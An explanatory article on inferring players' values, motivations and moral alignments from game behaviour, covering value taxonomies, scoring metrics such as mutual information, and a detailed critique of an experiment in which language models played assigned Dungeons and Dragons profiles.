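# Inferring people's values from their behaviour in games, and which values can be observed

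## What does it mean to infer a value category from play?

Inferring values from games means trying to work out what players care about, or hold to be right, from their choices in a video game, a role-playing world or an experiment with real money. Psychologists, economists, game researchers and computer scientists all do some version of this. Some want to adapt a game to its players, and others want to explain why people cooperate. Researchers usually assign the player a value category, which is a label such as "prosocial", "wealth-seeking" or "lawful good" from a list they fixed beforehand. They infer it from a record of the player's acts, though a single act can serve many values.

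Suppose a player in a fantasy game stops to help a merchant whose cart has lost a wheel. The player may pity the merchant, hope for a discount, or want an ally in the next town. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, list other motives for simulated players, which are language models told to play a character with an assigned value category. One character helps from moral obligation, another from compassion, a third because a rule requires it, and a fourth to keep the world in balance. The game logs the same action in every case. The same problem arises outside games. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that benevolence and conformity both promote cooperative behaviour, but benevolence does so from an internalised concern and conformity from a wish to avoid bad consequences for oneself.

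### Values, motivations, traits and preferences

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. On this definition, a value is both something to strive for and a standard for judging actions, people and events. Starace and Soule separate these two roles. They use *motivation* for the goal a player pursues in the game, and their simulated players pursued wealth, safety, exploration or speed. A *belief system* is the set of standards of good and bad by which a player judges which ways of pursuing a goal are acceptable. Two treasure hunters can share a motivation but differ in belief system, if one pays the merchant for a map and the other steals it. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since security is on Schwartz's list of values while safety is a motivation for Starace and Soule, but it separates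 what a player wants from what the player considers acceptable, which a single label tends to combine.

A personality trait describes how a person typically behaves, thinks and feels, but not what they consider important. A timid person may still value adventure. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent relations between Schwartz's values and the five broad traits of mainstream personality research, but the relations were not generally large.

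A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular outcomes, such as one division of money over another. Studies can test how far it reflects something lasting. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, followed American online workers for four years and repeatedly asked them to divide money with a stranger. People's rank order on a six-question measure of this kind correlated at 0.58 between the first wave and the last. Results from single games were less stable, and those from personality scales were mostly more stable. One choice in one game is therefore weak evidence of a person's lasting concerns.

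An observer can't see a value directly, because a value holds across situations and an act takes place in only one. The observer has to hypothesize a concern that would explain many acts together. People also rank their values by importance, and an act is evidence of that ranking only when it involves a sacrifice. A player who helps a merchant without giving anything up may care about him a great deal or hardly at all. If the player helps while the gate to a treasure chamber is closing, they have put something above the treasure, but the observer still doesn't know whether it was compassion or duty.

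### Four sets of categories, and how researchers know the right answer

Four classifications recur in this field. To test a guess, researchers need to know the player's actual category, called the *ground truth*, which they establish differently for each classification.

The nine moral alignments come from the tabletop game Dungeons and Dragons. They cross good, neutral and evil with lawful, neutral and chaotic, so that a lawful good character does right within the rules and a chaotic evil one harms others without regard for rules. True Neutral is neutral on both scales. Starace and Soule combined the nine alignments with four motivations into 36 profiles, and assigned the category by writing it into the language model's instructions. No study of human players can be as certain of a player's category, but the model may not behave as instructed. In one of the paper's examples, a prison warden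 offers power over helpless captives to a player whose profile is chaotic evil with a motivation of speed. The player reports the abuse to higher authorities because the sobbing sounds urgent, and the scoring scheme gives this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile. Starace and Soule suspect that the underlying model's safety training explains such behaviour, which they describe as widespread in their data. An observer could reasonably infer from this behaviour that the player was good, but the guess would be marked wrong because the assigned category was evil.

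Schwartz's ten basic values are meant to cover the core values that people recognise in all cultures. They run round a circle:

- self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure);
- achievement (success by social standards) and power (status and control);
- security, conformity (restraint of whatever might upset others) and tradition;
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which brings the circle back to self-direction.

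Neighbouring values on the circle have similar underlying motivations, and opposite values conflict. Two dimensions summarise the circle: self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and openness to change against conservation. The arrangement matters for scoring because mistaking universalism for benevolence is a much smaller error than mistaking it for power, yet both errors count equally in a plain tally of right and wrong answers.

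Here the ground truth comes from a questionnaire. Heilman and Kusev (2020), in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, used a recent version that divides the circle into 19 values. Respondents read 57 short portraits of people, each with a goal that is important to that person, and rate from 1 to 6 how much each portrait resembles them. Because respondents describe themselves, they may flatter or misjudge themselves. They also use rating scales differently, with some marking everything high, and the meta-analysis of traits and values recommends correcting for this. The questionnaire yields a profile of scores, so to assign one category the researcher must pick the highest score and discard the others.

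Outside judges may not do better than self-report. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people which of the 19 values they saw in 5,211 social media posts, and found low agreement. Every annotator of a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Judges watching someone mend a cartwheel in a game would have less evidence than these annotators, who had the words of a post to read.

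*Social value orientation* is the weight a person gives to others' payoffs relative to their own. People are usually categorised as prosocial, individualist or competitive, and the ground truth for a person's category is itself a set of further choices. In the Triple Dominance Measure, a person chooses nine times among three ways to divide points with a stranger. A typical set offers 480 points each (the prosocial option), 540 for oneself and 280 for the other (individualist), or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other (competitive). A person who makes at least six choices of one kind is assigned to that category. The competitive option pays the chooser less than the individualist one and no more than the prosocial one, so the only reason to choose it is to get further ahead of the other person.

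A newer instrument, the Slider Measure, has people choose from six ranges of possible divisions between themselves and another person. It converts the average amounts for self and other into an angle, which is larger the more a person gives away. Its designers, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, treat the orientation as a continuous quantity in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011) and think that sorting people into categories loses information. Their cut-off between individualists and prosocials is 22.45 degrees, so people at 22 and 23 degrees receive different labels for nearly identical choices. The prosocial category also combines two distinct motives, a preference for equal shares and a preference for the largest total.

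Choices are a less reliable standard than one might expect. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, compared the two instruments on 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. Among people whom both could classify, the instruments gave the same category 69.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A method that perfectly predicted one instrument's categories would therefore disagree with the other instrument on roughly three in ten of these people.

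Moral Foundations Theory, finally, divides moral concern into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first two protect individuals and the other three bind groups together. Researchers again rely on a questionnaire, which measures how strongly a person endorses each foundation. The "category" is therefore a high or low score on one of five scales, and nobody belongs to a single foundation. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) took such self-reports as the true labels for 7,633 Americans and tried to predict them from web browsing and phone use. They predicted demographic attributes well, and moral foundations and Schwartz's values less well. Errors in the questionnaire scores may explain part of this gap, because errors in the labels lower a predictor's score just as a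 lack of signal in the behaviour does. The care and fairness scales had reliabilities of only 0.76 and 0.74 out of a maximum of 1, whereas a person's age carries no comparable error.

### How to score a guess

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of players whom the observer labels correctly. It should be compared with the *chance level*, the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of categories if they are equally common. Accuracy does not show which categories the observer confuses, so researchers use a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the observer guessed each label for each true category.

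In an invented case, 300 players are split evenly into three categories. Wealth-seekers take whatever they can sell, carers help people out of compassion, and rule-followers help people because the law requires it. An observer who sees only the players' acts identifies every wealth-seeker but, with no evidence to separate the two kinds of helper, calls most of them rule-followers.

| True category | Guessed wealth-seeker | Guessed carer | Guessed rule-follower |
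|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeker | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Carer | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The observer is right 200 times out of 300, an accuracy of 67% against a chance level of 33%. *Recall* is the share of a category's true members whom the observer finds. It is 100% for wealth-seekers, 20% for carers and 80% for rule-followers. *Precision* is the share of guesses of a given label that are correct. It is 100% for wealth-seekers and 50% for both carers (20 of 40) and rule-followers (80 of 160). The observer cannot tell carers from rule-followers and labels 80% of each group as rule-followers, so the high recall for rule-followers only reflects how often the observer chooses that label.

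*Mutual information* measures what the guesses are worth in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Write Y for the true category and Z for the guess. Then

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the category before the guess, and H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after it. With three equally common categories, H(Y) is the base-2 logarithm of 3, or 1.585 bits. A guess of "wealth-seeker", which the observer makes a third of the time, leaves no uncertainty. Either of the other guesses leaves an even choice between carer and rule-follower, which is one bit. H(Y|Z) is therefore ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.667, and the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits, or 58% of what there was to learn.

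A second observer might also score 67%, but with errors spread evenly over all the categories. That observer's guesses carry only 0.33 bits, because every one of them is open to doubt. If the first observer instead merges carers and rule-followers into a single category of helpers, accuracy rises to 100% but the mutual information stays at 0.918 bits, because the observer has learned nothing new about anyone and has only stopped trying to tell the two groups apart.

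The number of categories changes the meaning of an accuracy figure in the same way. The following table assumes 40% accuracy, equally common categories and evenly spread errors.

| Number of categories | Chance level | 40% as a multiple of chance | Bits to be learned | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 11% | 3.6 | 3.17 | 0.40 |

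An accuracy of 40% is worse than a coin toss when there are two categories, but with nine it is a real achievement, even though it leaves seven-eighths of the uncertainty. Starace and Soule report that earlier studies reached 65 to 86% accuracy on two-way personality distinctions and 40 to 55% on the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, and they describe this as a decline. But if the categories were equally common and the errors evenly spread, 40% on sixteen categories would provide more information (0.69 bits) than 86% on two (0.42 bits).

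Value categories are seldom equally common. The Triple Dominance Measure classed 53.9% of Liu and colleagues' classifiable participants as prosocial. An observer who guessed "prosocial" for all of them without looking at their choices would therefore score well above the nominal chance level of 33%, even though the guesses would have zero mutual information with the participants' categories.

When researchers compute mutual information from an observer's guesses, it measures what that observer extracted from the record, which may be less than the record contains. A high figure proves that the information was there, but a low one may mean either that the behaviour never carried it, as theory gives some reason to expect, or that a better observer would have found it. Starace and Soule concede that their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

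## Which categories does the largest controlled experiment recover, and which does it confuse?

Starace and Soule ran the largest controlled experiment on inferring value categories from play, using simulated players. Their classifiers identified a player's motivation almost every time. They identified moral alignment about one time in three, compared with one in nine by chance, and recognised Chaotic Evil players far more often than players of any other alignment.

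### The players and the dungeon

Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, played all 36 profiles. Before each game, the researchers described the motivation in plain terms. They told wealth-seekers to risk their lives for riches, and players motivated by speed to want whatever saves turns. For the moral alignment, they gave only the name and a reference to the second edition of the game's handbook, so the model presumably relied on what it had learned about "lawful neutral" or "chaotic good" in training.

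The game is a text dungeon made up of a square grid of rooms with an entrance and an exit. On each turn, the model playing the game reads a description of the room and a numbered list of actions, then replies with a number and a short justification. Its memory covers the last seven turns. Its stated objective is to stay true to its character and find the exit, and it must not mention its moral alignment or motivation in the justification. A game ends when the model reaches the exit, when a magical object carries it there, or after 200 turns. The researchers discarded any game in which the model chose a non-existent action five times in a row.

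A room can hold an encounter, a piece of loot, both or neither. Encounters are moral dilemmas and test the player's moral alignment. In one, an officer offers the player power over other travellers in return for help with a corrupt scheme. The player has three options:

- engage, which is the response that suits the moral alignment the encounter was written to test;
- disrupt, which goes against that moral alignment;
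- ignore, which leaves the encounter open, so that the player can still act on it later.

Players in the next room hear a sound or glimpse what is going on, and can choose to investigate. Loot tests motivation by letting the player take or leave an object.

### Scoring an act against a profile

Starace and Soule scored every possible response on how well it fitted each category. The Golden Idol is valuable but heavy, so it separates players who want riches from players who want to move fast.

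| Motivation | Score for taking the idol | Score for leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 10 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 9 |
| Exploration | 4 | 6 |
| Speed | 0 | 10 |

A player who always chose the higher-scoring option would take the idol only when seeking wealth. Another object, the Wheel of Time, takes five turns off the game's counter. Taking it scores 7 for wealth and 9 for exploration, but 2 for safety and 4 for speed. (The low speed score is odd, because the accompanying text describes the wheel as attractive to players in a hurry.) If players followed the scores exactly, these two objects would identify every wealth-seeker and explorer, but would not distinguish players seeking safety from those seeking speed.

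Encounters offer no such shortcut. The researchers used keywords to score each combination of moral alignment and response, and allowed closely related moral alignments to receive identical scores in the same encounter because they expected such players to behave alike. Where Lawful Good and Neutral Good have the same scores, the same choice is in character for both players and can't distinguish them. The design therefore separates motivations but lets neighbouring moral alignments overlap, which is enough to explain some of the difference in the results.

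Players at opposite corners of the grid of moral alignments can act much alike, as the researchers' published examples show. When the officer offered his corrupt bargain to a Lawful Good player motivated by speed, the player publicly exposed him because his scheme was unjust and could harm innocent people. The Chaotic Evil player who reported the abusive prison warden had done much the same thing. Both acts scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency. The justifications differed, but the classifiers did not receive them.

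### Three phases and 10,338 games

The experiment ran in three phases. The first established a baseline on a small grid. The second used a larger grid to see whether more decisions per game would help, and the third replaced most of the loot with encounters.

| Phase | Grid | Games | Average recorded steps per game | Cells with encounters | Cells with loot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 19,413 | 7.9 | 30% | 60% |
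| 2 | 10 × 10 | 6,212 | 21.8 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 10 × 10 | 17,400 | 90.5 | 81% | 15% |

In the third phase, the player also asked a question about the room or the available actions before each decision. One question was about what a sceptre was worth, which points to wealth, and another was about whether anything blocked the way north, which points to speed. The player could not ask what it ought to do or feel.

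The main results come from the third phase, which began with 17,400 games in which players had stayed sufficiently in character. To check this, the researchers divided the points each player earned by the points they expected of its profile, and kept only games with a ratio of at least 0.7. They then removed 4,247 games that dated from the development of the environment, 1,658 that were incomplete or usable by only one of the two classifiers, and 1,157 that were too short or had too little activity. That left 10,338 games, or 59% of the total, with 1.2 million recorded steps. (The paper calls each step a "sequence", so the often-quoted figure of 1.5 million sequences counts steps, not games.) Because of the consistency check, the classifiers were not tested on players who had largely abandoned their characters, as human players might.

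They trained the classifiers on 7,232 of the games, used 1,547 to choose among settings, and kept 1,559 for the final test. All the steps from any one game went into the same set. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well in the test by recognising a game from training rather than the player's category.

### What the classifiers read

The classifiers received each step as a list of 4,653 numbers. Most of these came from a separate language model, which converted each of six pieces of text into 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The six texts were the descriptions of the room, the encounter and the loot, the action the player chose, the question it asked, and the resulting change in the game. The other 45 numbers recorded things like the player's position on the grid, how far the game had progressed, and how often the player had taken each type of action.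 Because the inputs included the player's questions, the classifiers had some of its words as well as its actions. The researchers also tried adding features based on Moral Foundations Theory, but dropped them after seeing no marked improvement.

The experiment used two kinds of classifier, a recurrent network and a transformer. A recurrent network reads a game one step at a time and updates a running summary. The version used here, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), has a mechanism that controls what the summary keeps and discards, and it reads each game both forwards and backwards. Information from early in a game can be lost over many updates before it influences the prediction. A transformer compares steps directly, so it can relate a choice in one room to a choice fifty turns later without keeping the first in a running summary. The transformer in this experiment compared steps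 within a window of 256, then averaged over the whole game before making its prediction.

The final system used a recurrent network to infer motivation and the transformer to infer moral alignment. The transformer read only the steps that involved an encounter or loot, about 56% of the total, because including simple movement had not helped it in preliminary tests.

### Motivation and moral alignment

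The gap between the two halves of the profile is very large.

| | Motivation | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 4 | 9 |
| Chance level | 25% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy of recurrent networks | 98–100% | about 24% |
| Accuracy of the transformer | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Bits to be learned | 2.00 | 3.17 |
| Bits recovered by the best classifier | 1.95 | 0.52 |

The recurrent network identified every player motivated by safety or speed, and 99.5% of the explorers and wealth-seekers. It mistook the remaining 0.5% of wealth-seekers for explorers, the only other players with a reason to take the Wheel of Time. The confusion matrix for motivation implies about 1.97 bits, rather than the published 1.95. The published figure also appears in an earlier version of the paper, whose classifier made slightly more mistakes, but the difference is too small to matter.

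The transformer recovered 16.3% of the available information about moral alignment. Its guess leaves an observer with 2.65 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely options instead of nine. By the same calculation, its guess about motivation narrows four options to practically one.

Still, the transformer's guesses carried 0.52 bits, about twice the 0.27 bits they would have carried with the same 34% accuracy but with errors spread evenly over the other eight labels. The errors must therefore follow a pattern, so even a wrong guess makes some moral alignments less likely than others. The guesses would be more useful to an observer who needed only a rough idea of a player's moral alignment than to one who needed the exact alignment.

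The accuracy of 34.0% is an average over three training runs, which scored between 33.1% and 34.6%. With 1,559 games in the test set, the margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. The researchers compared eight combinations of settings on games reserved for that purpose, where the best two tied at 32.5%. The one they rejected scored about 32% on the test. The transformer therefore probably identifies the player's moral alignment in roughly a third of games played by this model. It does worse when other language models play.

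Starace and Soule also combined the two classifiers to guess the full profile. The combined system was right 34.0% of the time, which they describe as 12.2 times better than chance, since random guessing among 36 profiles would be right 2.8% of the time. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from motivation. Near-perfect knowledge of motivation contributes a factor of 4 by removing a choice among four options, and moral alignment contributes the remaining 3.06. Measured in bits, motivation accounts for almost four-fifths of the information the combined system recovers. The confusion matrix for all 36 profiles also shows that when the system is wrong, it nearly always has the right motivation and the wrong moral alignment.

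### The neutral zone

The average of 34.0% hides large differences between the moral alignments.

| True moral alignment | Share of players correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Chaotic Evil | 59.4% |
| Lawful Evil | 41.6% |
| True Neutral | 33.9% |
| Lawful Good and Neutral Good (average) | about 31% |
| Chaotic Good and Chaotic Neutral (average) | 29.1% |
| Neutral Evil | 28.0% |
| Lawful Neutral | 23.2% |

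(The averages for pairs, and the figure for Neutral Evil, follow from the published averages and the overall accuracy. The paper prints an average of 29.2% for the three chaotic moral alignments, but this must be a misprint for 39.2%. With Chaotic Evil at 59.4%, an average of 29.2% would leave about 14% each for the other two, and no moral alignment scored below 23.2%.)

Each moral alignment had only about 173 games in the test set, so each of these figures could be off by 6 or 7 points. Chaotic Evil is clearly easier to identify than any other alignment. The order in the middle of the table means very little, and even the gap between True Neutral and Lawful Neutral is not much larger than you would expect from chance.

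The experiment shows that players who are both evil and chaotic stand out, but not that evil is generally easier to detect than good. The researchers emphasise the difference between the averages for evil (43.0%) and good (30.5%), and suggest that it arises because exploitative acts have fewer possible explanations than helpful ones. But most of the difference comes from Chaotic Evil. The other two evil moral alignments average 34.8%, and their lead of about four points over the good ones is within the margin of error for samples of this size. Neutral Evil players were no easier to recognise than good ones.

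The errors also lean towards True Neutral. The transformer gave this label to 16% of players, although only 11% were True Neutral, and just 23% of those guesses were correct. The players it mislabelled this way mostly had other neutral moral alignments or good ones. Starace and Soule call this region the *neutral zone*, a set of moral alignments, centred on True Neutral, whose members behave in ways that would suit several outlooks equally well, such as helping the merchant with the broken cart.

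These figures mean that, out of 100 players, the transformer labels 16 as True Neutral and is right about fewer than four of them. It misses another seven who are True Neutral. About 12 players get the label wrongly, compared with about seven if the errors were spread evenly. True Neutral therefore accounts for more than its share of the errors, but most errors involve the transformer choosing other labels, so the researchers overstate the case when they call it the default prediction. The transformer's frequent use of the label also inflates the 33.9% in the table. A classifier that gave the label to 16% of players at random would find 16% of the True Neutral players, so the 33.9% should be compared with 16%, not 11%.

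A guess of "True Neutral" is weak evidence, because it raises the probability that the player belongs to that category only from 11% to 23%. The label partly indicates that the player did nothing very distinctive.

### More dilemmas, larger networks

The third phase raised the share of cells with encounters that posed moral dilemmas from 30% to 81%, but the recurrent network's accuracy on moral alignment rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. This suggests that a shortage of moral choices was not the main problem. Adding the players' questions brought no further gain, because the questions mostly revealed players' motivation, which the network could already identify. Some questions did separate the moral extremes, since a player who asks how to free the captives is unlikely to share an outlook with one who asks how to exploit them. But asking how to help someone leaves a player's moral alignment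 as ambiguous as helping does.

The same change cut loot from 60% of the cells to 15%, but the network's accuracy on motivation went from 99.7% to 99.9%. The network needed only a modest number of well-chosen tests to identify motivation, and a quarter of the original loot provided enough.

In principle, two ideal encounters could do the same for moral alignment, since each allows three responses and there are nine categories. One encounter would separate good, neutral and evil players, and the other would separate lawful, neutral and chaotic players. Players in the third phase faced dozens of encounters and the network still could not tell them apart, so the number of encounters was not the main obstacle. Either the simulated players did not respond differently enough, or the network failed to pick up the differences.

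Some evidence suggests that the recurrent networks made poor use of the data they received. In the first phase, simple statistical methods that received only summary counts, such as how often a player had taken each type of action, identified 24.4% and 24.7% of moral alignments in games of about eight steps. The recurrent networks reached about 24%, even though their games were many times longer and they received the full text of every step. The games differed between phases, so this is not a strict comparison. When the researchers then changed the type of network, accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

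They had first tried making the recurrent networks bigger, without success. A network with 1.79 million parameters identified 25.0% of full profiles, one with 5.55 million identified 19.8%, and one with 7.7 million identified 19.6%. They conclude that the 24% limit applies to recurrent networks in general. The transformer identified 34.0% from the same kind of record, so the recurrent networks had missed some of the information in it, and the transformer may have too.

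### How the figures changed between versions

Starace and Soule published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and its results differ a good deal from those in the earlier versions.

In the first version, from 2025, summary counts identified motivation only about 51% of the time and classifiers that read the sequence of steps about 75%, against a chance level of 25%. The counts came from the short games of the first phase, in which a player met only a few pieces of loot. If errors were spread evenly, 51% on four categories amounts to about 0.23 bits, or 11% of the total information on motivation, while the same methods recovered about 3% of the information on moral alignment. Motivation was therefore easier to infer than alignment from the start, but the near-perfect scores came only with longer games and better classifiers, so an observer who sees only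 a few choices shouldn't expect to know a player's motivation either.

The first version also reported that an LSTM had identified 30.3% of moral alignments, well above what the researchers later called the ceiling for such networks. The final version gives 30.3% as a score for full profiles instead, and says it came from a single run that the researchers could not reproduce. It connects this outlier with the roughly 10% of runs that collapsed to the baseline when the random starting point was not fixed. But collapsing to the baseline lowers a run's score, so it doesn't explain an unusually high one.

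The first version also reported an accuracy of 42% for the 16 profiles at the corners of the grid, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil, and 25% for the 20 profiles with a neutral element. The right baseline for each figure is random guessing within its group, which succeeds 6.25% of the time among 16 profiles and 5% among 20. Accuracy was therefore 6.7 times chance for the corners and 5 times chance for the others, rather than the 15 and 9 times implied by the 2.8% chance level for all 36 profiles. The corners were still easier, though by less than the raw percentages suggest.

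The second version raised accuracy on moral alignment to 48.9%. The researchers credited *curriculum learning*, which trains a network on easy distinctions before hard ones. The transformer started with pairs of opposites, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil, and told them apart 85 to 92% of the time. It then trained on groups of four alignments (78 to 84%), the eight alignments other than True Neutral (61%), and finally all nine (52%). The researchers called the method a breakthrough and suggested that 48.9% was close to the theoretical limit of what can be inferred from behaviour.

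The final version withdraws this result. With one fixed division of the games into training and test sets, curriculum learning scored 28.2%, slightly below the 29.3% of ordinary training. A variant that froze part of the network in the later stages, as the second version had done, scored 11.6%, hardly better than guessing. The description of the procedure suggests that the earlier network may have scored well because it recognised some of the games used to check it. In the second version, each stage divided the games afresh but continued with the network from the stage before, so a game used to check the network at a late stage could have been among its training games earlier. The final version divides the games once and keeps the test games out of every stage. Starace and Soule do not confirm this explanation, but it would account for the size of the drop.

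The problem probably didn't affect the scores for pairs of opposites. The four pairs share no moral alignment, so no game from one pair could have been in the training data for another. If these scores are sound, a transformer can separate distant moral alignments quite well and mainly confuses neighbouring ones. That would be consistent with the extra information in its wrong guesses.

The change of procedure also rearranged the individual categories.

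| True moral alignment | Identified in the second version | Identified in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic Evil | 71% | 59.4% |
| Lawful Evil | 72% | 41.6% |
| Neutral Evil | 60% | 28.0% |
| Lawful Neutral | 66% | 23.2% |
| True Neutral | 1% | 33.9% |
| Good moral alignments (average) | 35% | 30.5% |

Lawful Neutral went from one of the easiest categories to the hardest, while True Neutral became easier. Both versions describe a neutral zone, but they make opposite errors around it. In the second version, the transformer almost never predicted True Neutral and, in uncertain cases, tended to classify neutral players as evil. In the final version, it predicts True Neutral too often, so anyone using it to sort players would mistake good players for neutral ones.

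The neutral zone is therefore best understood as a region where the classifiers have little evidence, and details of the training decide which label they assign by default. The gap between motivation and moral alignment appears in every version of the paper. It widened when the researchers corrected their procedure, with the ratio between the shares of available information recovered rising from about 3 to about 6. Chaotic Evil and Lawful Evil are the only moral alignments that rank near the top in both the second version and the final one.

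## How well do those results hold up?

The gap between motivation and moral alignment appears in every version of the experiment, but none of them isolates its cause. Starace and Soule believe that goals show more clearly in behaviour than moral standards do. The simulated players may also have had a clearer idea of their motivations than of their morals, or the classifiers may have missed differences that a better observer would have seen. The cause matters for applying the figures elsewhere, and the classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the researchers tried them on games by other language models.

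### Instructions for one half of the profile, a name for the other

The prompt explained each motivation but only named the moral alignment. The game tested motivation through loot, and the descriptions came close to direct instructions about loot. For example, the prompt told players seeking safety that protective items were "of the utmost importance". For the moral alignment, the model had to work out what a label such as "Lawful Neutral" meant, and then what such a character would do about a corrupt officer.

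If Llama 3.1-8B doesn't clearly distinguish Lawful Neutral from True Neutral, it will play the two alike, and any classifier will confuse them. The 34% accuracy would then partly reflect how well a small model has learned the alignment definitions. Naming the alignments without describing them almost certainly widened the gap, though nobody knows by how much. A test that reversed the treatment would help show this. Its prompts would give the motivations by name only ("you are a treasure hunter") and describe the moral alignments as conduct ("you keep every agreement, even with people you despise"). Starace and Soule do not report such a test.

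The prompt also asked the model to base its questions on its profile, which could reveal a motivation. But the recurrent network identified almost every motivation before the questions became part of the game, so the questions are less likely to explain the gap.

### Shared scores and discarded games

Some neighbouring moral alignments received identical scores. This did not influence the players directly, because their instructions did not include the scores, but it suggests that the researchers did not write the encounters to tell neighbours apart. Separating Lawful Good from Neutral Good would require something like an unjust law that one character obeys and the other breaks. Without enough such encounters, the classifiers had to rely on incidental differences between neighbours, which again widens the gap. Starace and Soule acknowledge that the neutral categories may be hard to recover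 partly because their definitions leave so much behaviour open.

The requirement that games be at least 70% consistent with the profile probably had the opposite effect. It removed players who had ignored their roles, which should have made the remaining ones easier to recognise. Motivation was already close to the maximum, so most of the benefit would have gone to moral alignment.

However, the check is weaker than it sounds, because it gives partial credit and adds up points over a whole game, including points for loot. A player can therefore pass after acting out of character in many encounters. Where neighbouring alignments share scores, a Lawful Good player who behaves like a Neutral Good one loses no points. A pass means only that the player stayed in roughly the right part of the alignment grid.

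The researchers also didn't save failed games, and they don't report how many there were or which profiles produced them. If the model often broke character as Chaotic Evil, only its more convincing performances would have reached the classifiers. Typical performances would then be harder to recognise than the 59.4% accuracy for that category suggests.

### A limit that nobody calculated

Starace and Soule call 34% a ceiling, although they leave open whether a better classifier could exceed it. They also say that the share of bits recovered shows how close they came to an ideal classifier, but even an ideal classifier might not recover all the bits. The 3.17 bits for moral alignment are the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the game. A classifier could remove all of it only if the players' behaviour completely revealed their moral alignment, and whether it does is the point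 in question.

An ideal observer would know how likely each kind of character is to choose each response, and would use that knowledge without error. It would begin by giving each of the nine moral alignments a probability of one in nine. After each encounter, it would multiply each probability by the chance that such a character would respond as the player did, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For responses r₁ to rₙ, and assuming that each response depends only on the encounter and the player's moral alignment A,

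P(A | r₁, …, rₙ) ∝ 1/9 × P(r₁ | A) × P(r₂ | A) × … × P(rₙ | A)

The observer would then choose the most probable moral alignment. No other method could label more players correctly from the same responses.

Under this procedure, small differences add up over repeated encounters. Suppose two characters each face 60 encounters, and one engages 60% of the time and the other 50%. An ideal observer would tell them apart in about 78% of games. If the rates were 52% and 50%, it would succeed in only about 56%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

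Starace and Soule could have done this calculation, since their scoring tables imply response rates for players who follow the design and the games contain the actual players' rates. If an ideal observer also managed only about 35%, the players' responses would be nearly indistinguishable and a larger classifier would be a waste of effort. If it managed 70%, the transformer would have missed most of the information in the games. Starace and Soule report no such figure, so the 34% is one classifier's result and does not establish a limit on what behaviour can reveal.

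### Does safety training give evil characters away?

Chaotic Evil players were the easiest to recognise, which Starace and Soule attribute to the distinctiveness of exploitative acts. But Llama, which Meta trained to avoid harmful conduct, may hesitate, soften the deed or find a harmless excuse for it when it has to play a villain. Given enough labelled games, a classifier can learn to associate such hesitation with the label "Chaotic Evil" without learning anything about evil. It would then fail to recognise villains, including human ones, who don't hesitate.

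Starace and Soule offer three replies. One is that if safety training had distorted the evil characters, it should also have obscured their motivations, yet the classifiers identified these almost perfectly. But the game tested motivation mainly through loot, and a model that refuses to abuse a prisoner may still take a golden idol. The Chaotic Evil player who reported the abusive warden, for example, passed up the chance to be cruel but still gave a reason that suited its motivation, speed.

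They also argue that safety training would affect all evil characters equally, whereas the classifier recognised 59.4% of Chaotic Evil players and only 28.0% of Neutral Evil ones. But there is no reason to expect equal effects. "Chaotic Evil" is arguably the most extreme label on the grid, so a safety-trained model could easily respond to it more strongly than to the others.

The consistency check can't guarantee evil behaviour. The researchers' remaining reply is that they set it before they knew that evil players would stand out, and that it would have removed characters who refused to be evil. But an evil character scored 0.9 out of 1 for reporting the warden, which protected prisoners. The keyword scoring may be responsible. The warden offers a position in a hierarchy, which suits a Lawful Evil character, and opposing him may have counted as suitably chaotic.

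Other evidence makes the objection more plausible. Yi, Jiang and colleagues found in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) that language models play villains poorly. They asked leading models of the time to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The characters ranged from Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, to Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Each model received a description of the character and a scene, and continued the dialogue. Language models rated the performances. Each score started at 5 and fell by half a point for every penalty point, with a further deduction for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogues.

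The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model that it *was* the character or that it was *playing* the character. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the difficulty begins with ordinary selfishness. A shortage of egoists in fiction doesn't easily explain this, because they made up 27.5% of the researchers' collection and moral paragons only 23.6%.

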